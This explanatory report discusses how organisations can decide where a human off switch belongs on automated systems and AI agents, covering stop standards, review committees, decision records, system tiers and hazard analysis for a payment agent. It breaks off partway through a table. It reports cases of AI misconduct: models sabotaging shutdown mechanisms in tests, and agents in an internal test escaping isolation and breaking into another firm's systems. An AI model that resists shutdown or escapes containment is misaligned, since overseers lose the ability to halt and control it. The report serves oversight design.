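# How organisations can review new technologies to decide where a human off switch belongs

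## What an off switch is and what the review has to settle

An off switch is any means by which a person can halt a running system or cut off its power to act. Examples include the red button beside an escalator, the command that ends a program, and an administrator's power to cancel the password that a piece of software uses to reach a bank account. Organisations now build or adopt many technologies that act with little human supervision, including driverless vehicles, trading software and, increasingly, AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. For each such system, a standing review has to decide before an emergency arises whether a person must be able to stop it, at what point, by whose order and on what evidence.

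Much of the vocabulary comes from factory machinery, where engineers have had to define "stop" exactly because people get hurt when the definition is vague.

### The emergency stop and its neighbours

An ordinary shutdown stops a machine in the usual order, when the operator chooses and without damage. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, manufacturers must fit a control for this "normal stop", which cuts power to the moving parts once they have stopped. An emergency stop is for present or imminent danger. It must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine by itself, though it may allow a restart.

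*Safety of machinery* (2006), the emergency-stop standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing. The 2015 edition keeps both conditions. The 2006 text also has a rule that the operator should not have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer must consider them in advance. This takes little thought for an escalator but a good deal for software that is halfway through moving a customer database. Much of a review's work goes into considering these consequences.

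An interlock prevents operation until some condition holds, and it works without anyone having to notice anything. The usual example is a guard around a blade. The machine cannot start until the guard is closed, and it receives a stop command as soon as the guard opens. If a worker could reach the blade before it stopped turning, European rules also call for a lock that holds the guard shut until the danger has passed.

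A dead man's switch, found on trains and lawnmowers, lets a machine run only while the operator holds a handle or presses a pedal. The switch detects only pressure, so it can keep the machine running when the operator isn't paying attention. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Modern trains add a vigilance device, which sounds a signal at intervals and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond. A software control that needs a manager's approval can fail in much the same way if the manager clicks "approve" on every request.

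The other two controls are automatic stops and guardrails. An automatic stop is one that the equipment or software triggers itself when a measured value passes a set limit, as when a chemical plant shuts down because the pressure has risen too far. A guardrail is a limit that applies while the system runs, such as a spending cap, a narrow permission or a required approval. Guardrails make harm smaller or less likely without stopping the system.

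Of these, the emergency stop is the one that depends on a person seeing the danger and acting in time. The European Union therefore allows manufacturers to use it only as a backup to other protection. It exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures that the danger requires. A review should likewise consider whether a system needs a different control, since on some systems a red button would reassure people without reducing the risk.

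### What happens to the power

Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. The scheme comes from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It has three categories, which appear in plain words in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual:

- Category 0: the machine loses power at once.
- Category 1: the machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and loses power once it stands still.
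- Category 2: the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and a risk assessment decides which, according to Control Design's trade-press article *Standards and options for e-stops*. Cutting the power at once is not always the safer choice. ISO notes that some equipment, such as brakes and the magnetic chucks that grip a workpiece, may have to keep running through an emergency stop. Category 2 leaves the power on, which suits a normal pause in production when the operator wants the machine ready to restart. Because a machine with power can still move, European rules require its controls to monitor and maintain the standstill.

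The categories apply to AI agents only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. An agent works with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software use an account or service. Revoking all of them immediately resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish its current step and then revoking them resembles category 1. Telling it to pause while it keeps all its access resembles category 2, and a "stop" button on a screen may do no more than that. Reviewers should find out which kind of stop a product provides.

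### Four questions about any stop

The categories describe the device, but not who will use it. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them, but nobody stopped the escalator until a transit employee did at 5:21. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they show that the results can be very different with the same machine and the same kind of button.

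Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses the case to argue that stopping is an institutional practice of which the device is only one part. Oren Perez is a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and his paper, a draft dated 4 October 2026, breaks any stop down into four questions:

1. What can a person interrupt? This includes where, how quickly and with what damage to everything around it. Perez's term is "technical affordances".
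2. Who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection? He calls this "interruption authority".
3. What evidence justifies the interruption? These are his "epistemic triggers".
4. Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop? This is "epistemic standing".

Evidence and knowledge are easy to confuse. A rule may make smoke in a railway carriage grounds for stopping the train without specifying whether a passenger's report of smoke is enough.

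Perez applies the questions to a dispute of June 2026, when the United States government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The technical means of stopping worked, but on Perez's reading nearly everything else was in dispute: whether the company or the state should have the power to stop the models, whether a demonstrated way around the safeguards was enough evidence, and who should have the last word on the models' safety. The same argument can easily arise inside one organisation, between the engineers who want to halt a system and the department that depends on it, and it is much better to have it before the system needs to be stopped.

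### Four types of stop

Perez also sorts stops into four types, according to where the difficulty lies. An escalator needs a simple stop, since anyone nearby can see the hazard and halting the machine is generally safe. A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop, because an abrupt halt can cause the very release that operators want to prevent. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. An AI agent needs a distributed stop, because its activity runs through several systems and often several firms at once.

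Perez answers his four questions differently for each type:

| Type and example | What a person can interrupt | Who may interrupt it | What evidence justifies it | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (escalator) | The whole machine, immediately | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Any bystander's |
| Sequenced (process plant) | The process, in stages | Qualified operators; regulators and courts | Thresholds set in advance | Certified experts' and regulators' |
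| Networked (railway) | Trains, by cords, brakes and signals that need coordination | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can start a stop and check alarms | Rulebook triggers for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Distributed (AI agent) | Single parts, while others may run on | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Largely the firm's own judgement | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

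The types are not strictly ordered by difficulty. Perez thinks a railway stop is generally no harder than a plant shutdown, though the difficulty lies in a different place, and real systems often combine features of several types. The bottom row is also a judgement about current arrangements. An organisation cannot change how the whole industry divides authority over agents, but it can at least write down who may stop the agents it runs itself and on what evidence.

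### Why agents belong to the distributed type

The language model in an agent chooses what to do, but it produces only output. When a user asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and nothing happens until a program with access to the email account carries the request out. In practice, several such programs are involved: one that runs the model step by step, connectors through which it calls its tools, and the services those connectors reach, which often belong to other firms.

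Stopping one part of an AI agent does not stop the whole agent. If someone shuts down the model, tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent may still run elsewhere. If someone cancels one credential, another connection may stay open. The model's developer, the organisation that deploys the agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of it.

The programs around the model are ordinary software, so ordinary measures work on them whatever the model produces. An administrator can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection.

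The parts of an off switch can be split between organisations, so that one detects the harm and another controls its source. This happened in July 2026, during an internal test of cyber capabilities at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents days later.

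Unlike trains and reactors, agents can also act against their own off switch. Perez cites experiments of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests, several of them on models from 2025, and he grants that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in real use. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the misbehaviours measured. Either rate is high enough that telling the model to stop does not count as an off switch. The switch has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

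Guardrails do not replace an off switch. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard list of software risks, recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires and asking for human approval before consequential actions. This is sound advice, but as Perez points out, neither measure halts a system that is already running. Organisations also cannot rely on custom or law to provide an off switch. Perez finds no stop at all in roughly 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed, and binding stopping requirements in only seven of the forty governance instruments he surveyed.

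### The order of the review

To settle these matters, an organisation first needs a review body, a standing group with the members, powers and independence to hold a project back. The body chooses which systems to examine and which controls each one needs, an off switch being one option. It answers Perez's question of what a person can interrupt in three steps. First, it finds the level at which a stop would take hold, anywhere from a single credential to a whole data centre. Second, it compares how long a fault takes to do serious harm with how long a person takes to notice and act. Third, it works out how to leave the halted system safe, how the work continues in the meantime and what must be true before a restart. The body then answers Perez's remaining questions by naming the people who may order a stop and the evidence they need. It checks these arrangements against what laws and governments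 require, ties its approvals to the stages between first design and wide use, and tests both the off switch and its own review. The next question is how much of this procedure the evidence supports.

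## The review body: its members, powers and independence

Most of the evidence about standing review bodies comes from universities, where committees must approve research on people before it begins. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, trace them to the Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of research ethics that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors left Black men untreated to see how the disease progressed. An organisation that needs a body to decide on off switches can copy much from IRBs, but the model has limits.

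### Research ethics committees

A researcher sends the IRB a protocol, which sets out what the participants will do and see. The board approves it, returns it with comments or, rarely, rejects it. The researcher may not collect data or pay participants until the board approves the protocol. A change to the design requires an amended protocol, and the approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years.

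This gives the board a veto at a definite moment, but only over a narrow range of harms. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs IRBs, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings. Boards generally interpret this as excluding risks to society, according to the website of Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review, a newer kind of committee. Many boards also do not count studies of algorithms as research on human subjects, so they never review most AI research.

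In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, describes a team developing wearable robots. The team had considered all the relevant risks to its volunteers and how to reduce them, but not the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

The other limit is that the IRB's job ends with the study. The amendment rule covers changes that researchers make to the study, but a system keeps changing while it is in use. The developer replaces the model, an administrator grants another permission, or a department finds a new use for it. Any of these changes can mean that the off switch reviewers approved no longer stops the whole system. A body that reviews working systems therefore has to approve a particular version with particular permissions,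 and review it again when either changes.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover the harms that IRBs leave out. No regulation required researchers to take part, so the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions across the university, agreed to hold back each grant until the researchers had completed the review.

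Applicants write a short statement, often a single page, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and on what they will do about them. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund to the panel. Two panel members, one from the project's field and one from a contrasting field, read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Some teams must then answer its concerns before it will recommend the grant. This exchange takes one to two weeks.

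Early applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers soon changed the form to require specific measures against each risk. Applicants for funding have a reason to play down harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) makes the same point about large public funders, whose criteria focus on public benefit and give applicants little incentive to mention anything else. When reviewers are deciding on an off switch, applicants will likewise offer reassurance if asked how likely a system is to misbehave. Reviewers will get answers they can check if they ask who can stop the system, by what means and how fast.

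A proposal to measure stress at work shows the strength and the weakness of the process. The researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team replied with a plan to protect its data, which did not address what would happen after somebody commercialised the device. The team finally committed to explaining the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a passage in a research paper will not stop an employer from using the device for surveillance.

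In its first year the ESR handled 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey after the review. Of these, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews with sixteen researchers, however, only four could point to a concrete change, one of whom had changed the project's guiding question to put privacy first. Six had barely started their projects and expected the review to shape them. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's concerns came too late because the team had already collected its data.

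These are the researchers' own accounts, published by the people who designed the ESR, although outsiders conducted the interviews. Twelve projects did not answer the survey. With so few responses, the true figure behind the 58% could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody asked the researchers about their attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied because of the ethics review. A changed design also does not show that harm was prevented. The panel's written comments are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised an issue that the researchers had not mentioned.

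The ESR has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, appearing in 80% of HAI's projects. Harm from errors and malfunctions, the kind of risk an off switch addresses, came up in 34%.

### Three degrees of power

Researchers must complete the ESR's review, but the panel only makes a recommendation, and Stanford HAI kept the final decision. HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, the current call for proposals, lists the panel's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria. The panel's power is easy to misjudge, and The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, had to update an article to clarify the panel's role in releasing funds.

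Some AI companies have also chosen an advisory design. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evaluators can look, warn and publish, but cannot stop anything. The paper, published in October 2026, found no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could order a stop. An advisory body is cheap and quick to set up. It may be enough where managers have a record of taking advice, but the managers who most need advice are free to ignore it.

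A body whose approval is required has more power, and the IRB is the clearest example. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a similar check, in which a central oversight process verifies before a release that risks have received appropriate attention. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also lists a programme for "sensitive uses and emerging technologies" under the company's release decisions. Such a check forces a discussion that a busy team might otherwise skip. But it has less influence after release, and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) treats the spread of agents as a reason for better observability and control.

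The strongest design adds the power to halt a system that is already running. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each leading AI laboratory to house an independent team with powers modelled on those of a bank supervisor, who can begin with a question, move on to a warning and then an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The team's powers would apply to a short, published list of actions, such as letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

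A review body may not use all the powers it has. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

For decisions about off switches, the middle design is the least an organisation should accept. If the body can only advise, an impatient sponsor can put a system into use without a working off switch. The body should also be able to suspend an approval, because otherwise the department that benefits from a running system decides whether to halt it. The body cannot meet quickly enough to respond to an emergency, so somebody on duty needs their own authority to stop the system.

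The Stanford researchers broadly supported giving the panel a veto over their work, and none of those surveyed disagreed more than slightly. Of the sixteen interviewed, eleven agreed to varying degrees, though five of them wanted the panel to reject a project only after repeated attempts to fix it. Others, mostly engineers, were more hesitant. One medical researcher said that an IRB would be in real trouble if it passed too many harmful studies, while the ESR faced no such consequence, and wondered how much authority the ESR should therefore have.

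### Members, money and procedure

The first ESR panel drew on nine university departments, from computer science to anthropology. An off switch calls for a different mix:

| Member | What this member has to find out |
|---|---|
| An engineer who did not build the system | What a stop would reach, and whether the system could get around it |
| Someone from operations | What depends on the system, and how the work would continue without it |
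| A security specialist | Who else could use the off switch, or disable it |
| A lawyer | Which laws and contracts require a stop or restrict one |
| Someone the system affects, such as a customer or a front-line worker | How harm first becomes visible, and whether anyone would listen to a report of it |
| An outsider with technical knowledge | What the insiders have stopped questioning |

This list is based on what a stop requires, not on a trial comparing different panels. The last two members are the easiest to leave out. The founders of the ESR call the lack of community members in their own process an obvious limitation.

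Independence depends largely on money and jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss a supervisor and who pays their pension. They warn of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while Enron paid it millions, before both collapsed. They prefer the approach at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks safety-critical software. For AI laboratories, they propose a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays the people who scrutinise it.

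An ordinary company cannot go that far, because it will inevitably pay most of its reviewers. It can still have its board appoint them for fixed terms, pay for reviews from a central budget and require the board to give written reasons before anyone removes a member. The outsider's fee should not depend on how many systems the body approves. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have reviewers declare their interests and observe a cooling-off period before taking a job with the organisation under review. They admit that these measures do not make reviewers fully independent, because the people who understand these systems have often worked for the firms that build them.

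The remaining rules determine what happens when a case becomes contentious. The figures below are reasonable starting points that each organisation should adjust.

- **Conflicts of interest.** Anyone who built or sponsored the system, or whose bonus depends on it, may give evidence but may not vote. Colleagues can also find it awkward to criticise each other, which is why the ESR's first round of comments is anonymous.
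- **Quorum.** A decision needs more than half the members, including the outsider and someone from operations or security. Otherwise a sponsor could schedule the meeting for a day when the likeliest objector is away.
- **Deadlines.** The body answers within ten working days of a complete submission, about the time the ESR takes. If it misses the deadline, the case goes to the board of directors. Silence never counts as approval.
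- **Urgent decisions.** Any one member can put a launch on hold for two days. Permitting an urgent launch takes two members, one of them the outsider, and the permission lapses after a week unless the full body confirms it.
- **Appeal.** The sponsor can appeal to the board within five working days, and the system stays off in the meantime. If the board overrules the body, a director signs the reasons.

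### A named owner and a written record

A committee can spread a decision so widely that nobody is responsible for it. To prevent this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every consequential decision have an owner, a person with defined authority whom others can later ask to explain the decision. A committee or a job title does not count. The owner has to be senior enough that naming them is more than a formality, and the organisation must not be able to hide who was responsible by substituting another name later.

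The owner's decision goes into a record, which the organisation has to write before it acts. The record covers five matters:

- where the evidence came from;
- which people challenged the plan in advance, and on what grounds;
- whose decision it was;
- whether there was still a way to halt or reverse it;
- how it turned out, which somebody adds later.

The challenge to a decision matters most, and it has to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going ahead. The record must show whether the owner accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it. Under the proposal, an independent supervisor reads everything, while the public sees a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object safely. The name of anyone who overrides a warning does appear. The proposal compares this protection to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker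 can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

The proposal is mainly for AI laboratories, but it extends the same record to hospitals, banks and factories that use AI. Where a review body exists, the executive who asks for a launch is the natural owner of that launch. The chair can sign for the body's approval or refusal, and the other members' objections serve as the challenge.

Agents need an extra entry, because an agent keeps carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they treat the figure as rough.

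One objection to putting people's names on decisions is that they will protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this seriously and mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A named executive might likewise reject every useful system that carries any risk, or demand so many signatures that responsibility is again spread across many people.

They reply that a later review should judge how the owner decided, whatever the result. It would check whether the owner disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. An owner whose reasonable decision turned out badly could then cite the record in their defence, but one who ignored a warning without giving a reason would have no defence. They concede that this reduces the problem but does not remove it, and that a complex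 failure cannot always be traced to one person.

The reply should reassure an owner who fears being blamed for bad luck, but it is less effective against other kinds of defensiveness. An owner can learn to write impeccable records, with a fluent answer to every warning, and still decide badly. Refusal also remains the comfortable choice if the organisation examines only what it approved. Requiring the same record for a refusal, including what the organisation gives up by going without the system, would partly remedy this.

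The scheme is unproven. The authors draw on fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the bank supervisor, but accept that neither these nor the governance theory they cite shows that their measures will work for AI. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Delay and automatic approval

Critics of review bodies tend to complain either that they hold up useful work or that they approve everything.

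The Stanford evidence on delay is fairly encouraging. Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist who co-founded the ESR, expected protests about red tape but found every survey respondent willing to take part again. But among researchers whose projects passed without revision, 37% would do so only if they had to. Nearly all the interviewees said that a heavier process would take more time than they had. After repeated rounds of correspondence, one engineer called the last round "busy work" because the questions were not going to change the design. *Atomist or holist?* lists high opportunity costs among the general problems of ethics statements for AI research.

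One to two weeks is a small part of a months-long grant cycle but a long time for a team that releases software every few days. Surveys of successful applicants cannot measure what society loses when a good project starts late. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that good records would let companies move faster, because a hospital or a bank can adopt a system only as quickly as it can defend the decision. This is plausible, but they present it as an argument, not a finding, and admit that it depends on customers asking the right questions.

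A review body can reduce delays by spending less time on easy cases. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that having staff screen proposals first could roughly halve the number that need the full panel. HAI advised the National Science Foundation that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel may take less time than building a separate process. A company could similarly add reviewers to its existing security or change-control meetings, provided that those reviewers have the power to refuse proposals.

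Low rejection rates seem to support the charge that review bodies approve proposals automatically. The ESR supported all of its first 41 proposals, and IRBs rarely reject anything. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. That year, it accepted several papers on the condition that they address ethical concerns, and rejected only one on ethical grounds.

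An influential panel may still reject few proposals, because teams may drop their worst ideas before they apply and the panel can get a project changed instead of refusing it. The ESR sent 16 of its 41 proposals back for a response. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops.

Even that number can make a body look more effective than it is if its changes are trivial, as the stress-sensing project suggests. At least one member of the Stanford panel wanted to veto several projects that the panel later supported. Outsiders can learn more from this kind of disagreement than from the final tally, so a review body should record each member's vote and require a written answer to every dissent before it approves a system.

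## Choosing which systems to review and which controls they need

A review starts with a list of the systems the organisation runs and a short form that identifies the few worth examining closely. The review body cannot examine every piece of software, and most software needs no off switch beyond the ordinary way of closing it.

### Listing the systems

The US government publishes an annual list of its uses of AI. The 2025 list had about 3,600 entries, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the rise came from changes in how agencies count. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, including the addition of research projects, rather than any major change in how the agency used AI.

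An organisation should list the systems it may have to stop, with a separate entry for each set of permissions a product has been given. For example, a commercial assistant that summarises contracts for the legal department has one entry. If the sales department connects the same assistant to outgoing email, that use needs a second entry, because the assistant can now send emails that somebody may need to stop. Each entry gives the system's owner, its purpose, and the accounts and services it can reach.

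Departments asked to report their own systems will forget some and keep quiet about others. IT staff can check the departments' reports against existing records, such as those showing which credentials administrators have issued, which software the organisation pays for and which outside services its network contacts.

### Five questions

In a hypothetical firm, the finance department wants an agent to pay suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. It makes 20 payments a minute, averaging $2,000 each. The directors have decided the firm can bear at most $200,000 in wrong payments. The department's first proposal also allowed the agent to change a supplier's bank details whenever the supplier wrote to say they had changed.

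The same department wants an assistant to draft replies to suppliers' questions. The assistant can read the invoice records but cannot send anything. A clerk copies each draft into an email, corrects it and sends it.

Five questions separate the two systems, and the firm can answer all of them from records or a simple test:

| Question | Payment agent | Drafting assistant | Where to find the answer |
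|---|---|---|---|
| Can it act without a person approving each action? | Yes | No, a clerk sends every email | The permissions on its accounts |
| How fast can it act? | 20 payments a minute | No faster than the clerk | Rate limits and test logs |
| How far does the effect spread? | To the firm's bank account and every supplier | To one exchange of emails | The list of connected systems |
| Can someone undo it? | Only in part, since completed payments have to be recovered from whoever received them | Yes, by deleting the draft | The bank's terms and a trial recall |
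| Who depends on it? | Suppliers waiting for their money | Clerks, who can write their own replies | The staff who did the work before |

An opinion article in Gulf News distinguishes drafting an email to a supplier from sending it, and checking an invoice from paying it. The same model can do both tasks in each pair, so reviewers cannot tell them apart by testing the model.

If the finance department had a clerk approve every payment the payment agent makes, the clerk would have three seconds for each. That is too short to check a payment, so the agent would in practice be acting alone. Reviewers should therefore ask how many approvals one person gives in an hour. They should also judge what a system can do by the permissions on its accounts, not by what its builders intend.

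### Three tiers of review

The answers place each system in one of three tiers:

- **Registration only.** A person approves every action and has time to read what they approve. The owner lists the system, and nobody reviews it further until its permissions change.
- **Short review.** The system acts by itself, but slowly, within one department, and staff can undo anything it does. An engineer and someone from operations check its permissions and confirm that its ordinary shutdown works.
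- **Full review.** The system acts by itself and at least one other answer is worrying: it works faster than people can follow, its effects spread outside the department, nobody can fully undo them, or people would suffer if it stopped. The whole body examines it.

One worrying answer is enough to send a system to full review. If the body averaged the answers into a score, four reassuring answers could hide that nobody can reverse what the system does. The drafting assistant goes on the register, and the payment agent goes to full review.

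A full review should also look at the department that will use the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they may have trouble learning. Both were technically promising but stalled before wider use because the institution was not ready for them. In the photograph project, collecting data from more schools took over six months, largely because each site had to agree.

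Legara and colleagues would check, among other conditions, whether qualified people are available to review the output and whether somebody has clear authority to override it. They warn that human review becomes nominal without these. They drew the framework from the same two cases and do not present it as a validated way to predict failure. But the questions take only a few minutes and are worth asking, because a department that cannot name anyone able to override a system probably cannot stop it.

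### How the US federal test compares

US agencies sort their systems by a different test, set out in a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under this test, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, access to government services, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies still work from the memorandum, and the Department of Homeland Security used its definition when revising the department's AI policy in September 2026, as MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports.

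Agencies must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give it a suitable fail-safe. They had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements and had to stop using any system that did not comply, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The federal test and the five questions identify different systems. A program that scores applicants for a benefit can be high-impact even though it never acts, because an official relies on the score. An off switch adds little there, since the official can set the score aside. The payment agent makes no decisions about anyone's rights or safety, and an agency could plausibly leave a similar agent out of the high-impact tier no matter how much money it moved. An organisation may well need both the federal test, to find unfair or dangerous decisions, and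 the five questions, to find systems that somebody may have to stop quickly.

The federal definition also leaves more room for dispute, because an agency can say that a tool only supports the person who decides and so isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. An administrator can look up whether a program can send a payment without approval, which leaves much less to interpret.

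The April deadline gave agencies a reason to reconsider their labels. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had changed two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, one of them Microsoft's Copilot office assistant. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records-management system. The new labels exempted these tools from the requirements, and the agencies that chose the labels would otherwise have had to do the work of complying. The labels may still be right, since an office assistant is rarely a danger to the public. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment.

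A firm can guard against convenient labels by having the review body, not the sponsor, set the tier. Any move to a lower tier should require a written reason. The body can also rescreen a few systems chosen at random from the register each quarter.

Exceptions need similar treatment. The revised Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that these waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. A firm will sometimes have good reasons for an exception, but only the review body should be able to grant one, and each exception should lapse after a few months.

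### Finding the hazards with STPA

Reviewers can use five questions to establish that the payment agent needs a full review, but not to identify what could go wrong. To do that, they can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers apply to aircraft and autonomous vehicles. Reviewers use it to find harm that can arise when every part works as designed. For example, an agent can pay a convincing forged invoice without malfunctioning, so reviewers who looked only for broken parts would miss the problem.

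The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with losses, which are outcomes unacceptable to someone with a stake in the system. The firm might list wrong payments of more than $200,000 and suppliers stopping deliveries because they haven't been paid. The list needs the second loss because an agent that stayed off permanently would otherwise look perfectly safe.

Reviewers then look for hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, the engineers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the firm cannot control whether a fraudster sends it a forged invoice, but it can control whether it pays an account that nobody has checked.

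Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also warn against describing a hazard as "unsafe", which only restates the problem, and against naming a cause such as a distracted operator, which narrows the search too early.

Each hazard, turned round, becomes a safety constraint, a condition that the system has to meet. A further constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

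| Hazard | Constraint | If the hazard occurs anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Money leaves for an account that the firm has not verified | The agent pays only verified accounts | Staff detect the payment and ask the bank to recall it |
| The agent pays money that the firm does not owe | Every payment matches an approved order and an unpaid invoice | Staff detect the error and recover the money |
| Wrong payments go out faster than staff can detect and stop them | Staff can stop wrong payments before they total $200,000 | The agent slows down or holds its payments until staff catch up |
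| Due invoices stay unpaid | The firm pays on time whether or not the agent is running | Staff pay the most urgent invoices by hand |

The handbook advises leaving solutions out at this stage because naming one early can hide a better one, so none of these constraints mentions an off switch. An off switch could satisfy the constraint on speed, but reviewers still have to compare it with other options.

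Reviewers next map who controls what, showing how orders pass down and information comes back up. The finance director sets the spending limits, the payments supervisor can pause the agent, the agent sends instructions to the bank, and the bank moves the money. The people on the map act on what they believe is happening below them, so reviewers have to ask where those beliefs come from. If the supervisor sees only a dashboard that the agent fills in, a payment that the agent has recorded wrongly will look normal, so the supervisor needs to receive the bank's confirmations separately.

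Reviewers then take each order on the map and ask how it could lead to a hazard. STPA considers four possibilities: the order is missing, it does harm when given, it comes at the wrong time, or it ends too soon or lasts too long. It is easy to apply these to the agent's payments and forget the stop command, because people tend to assume that stopping is always safe. All four apply to it:

| What goes wrong with the stop | What happens at the firm | Constraint that follows |
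|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent pays invoices twice while the supervisor is at lunch and the deputy thinks someone else is watching | Whenever the agent runs, one named person is on duty who can stop it |
| It comes late | The supervisor sees the duplicates but waits for the finance director's permission | The person on duty can stop the agent without asking |
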